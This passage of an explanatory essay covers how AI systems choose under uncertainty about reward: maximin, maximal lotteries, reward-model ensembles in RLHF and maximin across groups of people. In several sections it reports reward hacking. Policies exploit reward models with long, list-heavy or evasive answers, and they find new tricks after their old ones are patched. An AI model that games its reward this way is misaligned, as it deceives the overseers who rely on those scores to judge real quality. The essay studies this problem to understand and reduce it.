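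If we measure values from the expert's route, that route is worth 0 under both A and B, and the other route is worth −10 under A and +20 under B, so maximin takes the expert's route. If we measure from the other route, it is worth 0 and the expert's route is worth +10 under A and −20 under B, so maximin takes the other route. Maximin takes the option we measure from unless some alternative beats it under every candidate. Scale no longer matters here, because dividing B by 10 doesn't change any signs.

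They therefore argue that rewards need a reference point, and they tried three:

- The robot's starting state, which makes it stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- The average features of the behaviour that the proxy produced in training, which makes the robot try to repeat that behaviour.
- A measure of how much reward is available overall under each reward function, which favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate.

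The training average worked best in their tests. They suspect this was because the new maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a similar path. They expect the best choice to vary between situations. Taylor's status quo and Syed and Schapire's demonstrator also serve as reference points in their proposals. A reference point can be a sensible choice, but it comes from the designer, not the behaviour.

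They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step worked much better than taking it over a whole path, probably because the robot had only a sample of reward functions. To avoid several dangerous terrains at once, the whole-path version needs a single sampled function that penalises all of them, whereas the step-by-step version can use a different one for each. Huang and colleagues later criticised the step-by-step version as perhaps too pessimistic.

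In the main experiment, lava covered 5% of the new maps. The robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava sensor and only saw raw measurements. It did worse when a classifier had labelled each square as grass, dirt or target. The labels are not a linear function of the raw measurements, which made it harder for the robot to find reward functions that matched the behaviour.

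Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. They think the solution is for the robot to ask the designer more questions, to reduce the uncertainty rather than choose a rule for acting under it.

Penalising variance instead of using the worst case still requires choosing a zero. At first, the other route has no variance, and the expert's route has a standard deviation of 15. After we subtract 40 from A, the other route's standard deviation is 20 and the expert's is 5, so the penalty falls mainly on the other route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, compared a variance penalty with worst-case planning. Both methods kept the robot close to its starting point, but they produced different routes.

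### Maximal lotteries

A rule that uses only each candidate's ranking of the policies doesn't need a zero or a scale. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* suggests holding an election in which the possible utility functions are the voters, their probabilities are the numbers of votes, and the policies are the options. For any two policies, the margin is

M(π, π′) = weight of candidates that favour π − weight of candidates that favour π′

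A *maximal lottery* is a way of choosing a policy at random that no other lottery beats on average:

E[ M(π, π′) ] ≥ 0, with π drawn from the maximal lottery and π′ from any other

This is also a maximin rule, but the imaginary adversary picks a rival policy instead of a reward function. Subtracting 40 from A or dividing B by 10 doesn't change the margins. With equal weights, the two routes tie before and after either change. If A has 51% of the weight, the agent takes the expert's route every time.

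A simpler way to use rankings is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method that gives each option a point for every option it beats under each candidate reward function. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) show in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that removing a losing option can change the winner. This is their example, adapted to drinks. Suppose five reward functions have equal weight. Three rank tea first, coffee second and water third, and two rank coffee first, water second and tea third. Coffee gets 7 points, tea 6 and water 2, so coffee wins. Without water, tea would win by 3 to 2.

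The maximal lottery selects tea in both cases, because tea beats each of the other drinks by 3 to 2. If the rankings form a cycle, so that tea beats coffee, coffee beats water and water beats tea by equal margins, it selects each drink a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a proof that the maximal lottery is the only random voting rule that meets the main requirements of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, adapted to lotteries.

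*Maximal lotteries for value learning* also proves that an agent using this rule never does worse by looking at free evidence about what the person wants. This is an advantage over some earlier designs, in which an agent could do better by its own standards by avoiding that evidence.

The drawback of the maximal lottery is that it ignores how much is at stake. In the post's main example, Ann asks Bob for her favourite fruit, which is equally likely to be apples, bananas or oranges. She doesn't like the other two at all. Bob can buy ten of one kind, or a basket with one of each. The basket beats ten of any one kind two-thirds of the time, so under the maximal lottery Bob buys the basket, and Ann gets one piece of fruit she likes. If he bought ten of a random kind, she would get 3.3 on average. Bob would prefer that under averaging, or under maximin if he can randomise.

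The version in the post compares final outcomes, which can lead to bad choices even when the agent knows the utility function exactly. The agent prefers a certain $10 to a 10% chance of $1,000, because the $10 gives the better outcome nine times out of ten. It also prefers a 60% chance of $101 to a certain $100. Comparing expected utilities would fix this, but the author worries that the agent might then try to distort the beliefs used to calculate them, whether its own or Ann's.

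The rule is also fragile because it counts a tiny advantage as much as a huge one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of voting theory for AI, notes that adding a near-copy of an option can change the lottery, however close the copy is, although adding an exact copy does no harm.

Whether to ignore the stakes depends on whether the observer knows them. Halpern and colleagues report that if utilities lie between 0 and 1 and β is large, no rule based on only one softmax choice per person can guarantee more than about 2/β of the best possible average utility. Maximal lotteries achieve that guarantee, which is a good reason to use them when behaviour doesn't reveal the strength of preferences. An observer who trusts the softmax model and knows β has already inferred those strengths, and would discard that information by using maximal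 lotteries.

The rule also needs weights. One commenter on the post objected that the rule doesn't specify how the agent should interpret human actions as evidence about utility functions, so using it requires an existing solution to the inverse problem.

The weights can also make the lottery's choice depend on scale. Suppose every mixture of A and B fits and all have equal weight. If p is the weight on B within a mixture, the other route is better for every p above 1/3, so it wins two-thirds of the vote. If we divide B by 10 before mixing, the other route is better only for p above 5/6, and the expert's route wins with five-sixths of the vote. The lottery uses only rankings, but its choice changes because rescaling B changes what "equal weight" means.

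## Which rule has done better on reward models learned from human feedback?

Neither rule has done much better than the other. Several research groups have trained sets of reward models on choices between language models' answers, then scored new answers by the mean or the minimum of the reward models' scores. The mean has usually done about as well as the minimum, or slightly better. The minimum has helped most when the reward models were small and their training data was noisy.

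### A reward model is an inverted choice model

Training a reward model means inverting a very simple policy. A person reads two answers to a prompt and picks one. The developer assumes that this choice follows a softmax with a β of 1, which for two options is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and then fits the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Many reward functions fit the comparisons, because these cover only a tiny share of possible answers. A model's scores for the rest depend on how it generalises, so two models with the same training data can disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared their data and most of their network. The variance of their scores for an answer averaged more than 4, which is a standard deviation of about 2. This is a lot of disagreement, because under the Bradley–Terry model a person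 choosing between two answers whose scores differ by 2 picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. A group of such models, called an *ensemble*, is a rough sample of the feasible set.

Comparisons also don't determine the overall level of a model's scores for each prompt, but the minimum across models depends on that level. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The designer chooses this zero, as with the reference points in inverse reward design.

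The minimum in these experiments is also stricter than maximin over policies, because it can come from a different reward model for each answer.

### The first comparisons

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test whether ensembles reduce *overoptimisation*, in which a system's score keeps rising while the real quality of its answers falls. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to measure real quality. This model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers trained five much smaller reward models on the labels, changing only the random seed. In one version all the labels were correct, and in the other 25% were wrong, which is roughly how often human raters disagree.

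They used the ensemble in two ways. The first was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The mean and the minimum gave similar gains. With noisy labels, answers chosen by the minimum beat a single model's 58.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the mean. But the mean started to overoptimise on noisy labels, while the minimum didn't.

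The minimum had a clearer advantage in the other use, reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, of 7 million parameters, a policy trained on the minimum beat policies trained on single models 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% for one trained on the mean. The minimum stopped overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

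The wrong labels in this test were random, so they didn't favour any particular kind of answer. Real raters can have biases that push every reward model in the same direction.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and a more varied ensemble. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each, with different random seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models made from different language models scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

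The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles had five members, each from a different original copy. The system chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
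| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Assistant answers | 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

The minimum beat the mean only for the smallest models on summaries. Elsewhere the mean led by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points. Using an ensemble and having variety within it both mattered more than the choice of rule. On summaries, an ensemble of five of the largest models that shared an original copy reached only 87.3% with the mean.

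The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles also did better in this test, but it showed more overoptimisation after reinforcement learning than the test with the larger reward model.

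### Errors that every member shared

Both rules fail when all the models make the same mistake. If every model scores lists 1 point too high, the mean and the minimum are also 1 point too high.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean, about half of the model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. When the goal was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims is rarely wrong. The ensemble's individual members rewarded the same habits.

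People did slightly prefer longer summaries, so the reward models' preference for length partly reflected a human one. The policy pushed that preference far beyond the range of the training data, to answers about which the data gave no evidence and the models all extrapolated in the same way. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning near the training data, but it can disappear further away, where a warning matters most.

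### What newer work has changed

Recent results make the minimum's early advantage look less general. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six rules using five reward models and school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each question. On 120 test questions, the minimum picked a correct answer 13 times, the mean 12 times and the best single reward model 9 times. No rule differed reliably from the mean. The mean was less prone than the minimum to overstate the quality of its chosen answers.

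This was a hard test for any rule, since only about 3% of the answers were correct and most questions had no correct answer to find. The test could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points between the mean and the minimum.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If all five models give an answer 3 points, it may be worth 3, or it may be worth 1 and all five overrate it by 2. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an observer needs evidence of quality from outside the scores, just as an observer who doesn't know how a person plans needs evidence from outside her behaviour.

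Shared errors also limit what a larger ensemble can achieve. If the errors of J models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble's mean is as reliable as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Four of the models they tested were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a ρ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured the errors against another reward model, and any mistake in that model looks like an error shared by all the others.

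This weakens the theoretical case for the mean. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved that a system trained on the mean of n reward models approaches the ideal result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve it. But the proof assumes that the models are independent draws around the true reward, so that their errors cancel as more models are averaged.

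With longer training, a model can still learn to exploit an ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from the combined judgements of several models. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's score kept rising, because the language model had found tricks that worked on all the evaluators.

Correcting the known errors doesn't solve the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on examples of the tricks a policy had used to exploit it. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one, and a policy trained on it found mostly different tricks.

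### Between the mean and the minimum

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the two rules are the extremes of a single formula. If the models' scores for an answer are r₁ to rₖ, the cautious score is

−τ ln[ (1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/τ) ]

A large τ gives the mean, and a τ close to zero gives the minimum. Values in between give low scores extra weight but still count the others.

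Suppose four models score an answer 2 and a fifth scores it −1, while all five score another answer 1. The first answer has a higher mean (1.4) but a lower minimum (−1), so the two rules choose different answers. Its cautious score is 1.24 when τ is 5, still above the second answer's score of 1, but only 0.43 when τ is 1. The choice switches when τ is about 2.2.

The mean suits a developer who thinks the ensemble's spread can be ignored, and the minimum suits one who thinks the reward could be wrong in almost any direction. Coste and colleagues also tried an intermediate rule, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. In their reinforcement learning tests with noisy labels, it did at least as well as the mean at every size of reward model. Hahami and colleagues point out that this rule can give an answer a lower score than any model in the ensemble did. The rule also relies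 on a poor estimate of the variance, which has a typical error of about 71% with five models. Hahami and colleagues suggest conditional value at risk when low scores are rare but extreme.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum to a method that trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a single reward model to be pessimistic instead of using an ensemble. On a summarisation task, a policy could maximise this model's score, with no penalty for moving away from the original language model, and still write good summaries. So a cautious method can work well even where taking the minimum of five similar models adds little.

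### When the set stands for different people

Maximin has a different justification when the reward functions belong to different people. Suppose 80% of people always choose short answers and 20% always choose long ones. Their combined choices look exactly like those of one person who prefers short answers but chooses long ones by mistake a fifth of the time. Short answers are best for everyone if the minority choices were mistakes, but always wrong for a fifth of users if those choices came from a second group.

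Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must misrepresent such groups. With two groups, the distance between its parameters and those that fit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here ε measures how differently the two groups choose, η is the group's share of the data, and D limits the size of the features that describe an answer. The guaranteed error is four times as large for a group with 20% of the data as for one with 80%.

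The method first sorts people into groups. It starts with one reward model per group, assigns each person to the model that best predicts their choices, and retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it. It repeats the assignment and retraining, then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

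A larger test used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, with GPT-4 in place of human raters. With two groups of equal size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 72% of the larger group's choices but only 42% of the smaller group's, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's, judged by each group's standards. Group B is the smaller group wherever the sizes differ.

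| Pair of groups | Judged by | Maximin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| | Group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | Group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| | Group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | Group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| | Group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Maximin helped group B without obviously hurting group A. But its reward models came from evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is with the single reward model for equal groups. Against that model, group B gained 2 to 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 7 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

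These results don't tell us whether maximin is a good response to uncertainty about one person. With one person, at most one candidate reward function is hers, and each candidate's weight is the probability that it is hers. Averaging maximises her expected utility, and more evidence about her can show which candidate is right. When people disagree, every reward function is right for somebody, and the weights are shares of the population. A low score is then an actual loss for some group, and more data won't remove it. Chakraborty and colleagues defend maximin with the egalitarian principle that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members. Someone can accept that principle and still prefer averaging when the uncertainty is about one person's wishes.

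The opposing view is that a system should add up everyone's utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this utilitarian rule on the grounds that it follows from widely accepted axioms. But pooling people's choices does not reliably identify the option with the highest total utility. Suppose 80% of people value a short answer 1 unit more than a long one, and 20% value a long answer 5 units more. If everyone chooses according to the softmax model, 59% of the pooled choices favour short answers, although long answers give the higher total utility. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a third rule, which reproduces each group's preferences in proportion to its size. A system could then give short answers most of the time and long ones some of the time.

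Maximin between groups still needs a common zero and a common scale, so comparisons alone can't show which group is worst off.

### Five models are a small sample

The ensemble experiments compare two ways of combining a handful of similar models, which is a much easier problem than choosing a policy for the full feasible set. Suppose 1% of the reward functions that fit the data would reveal a serious fault in an answer. If the five models were drawn independently from the feasible set, the chance that at least one would reveal the fault is only about 5%. For a fault that 10% of the reward functions would reveal, the chance is 41%. Models with correlated errors would usually be less likely to reveal it.

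Maximin over the full set would avoid answers unlike any that people have compared, just as it avoided unfamiliar terrain. But five neural networks may all give such an answer a high score because they generalise in similar ways, in which case taking the minimum of their scores provides no protection.

Liu and colleagues took the worst case over every reward function with a given correlation to a proxy. The resulting rule behaves quite differently from an ensemble's minimum. It weights the proxy score by the correlation, then subtracts a penalty that generally grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes a similar penalty, which may help explain why Coste and colleagues' minimum worked best when they kept a small penalty. It also means that when they compared the mean with the minimum, they were partly comparing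 two cautious methods.

Kim and colleagues built a feasible set for a language model's tool use but picked one reward function from it, so they tested neither rule. In the two 2023 studies, every reward model trained on comparisons was based on the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The ensembles in those studies therefore sampled different reward functions under one behaviour model and left out those that would fit if people chose in some other way.
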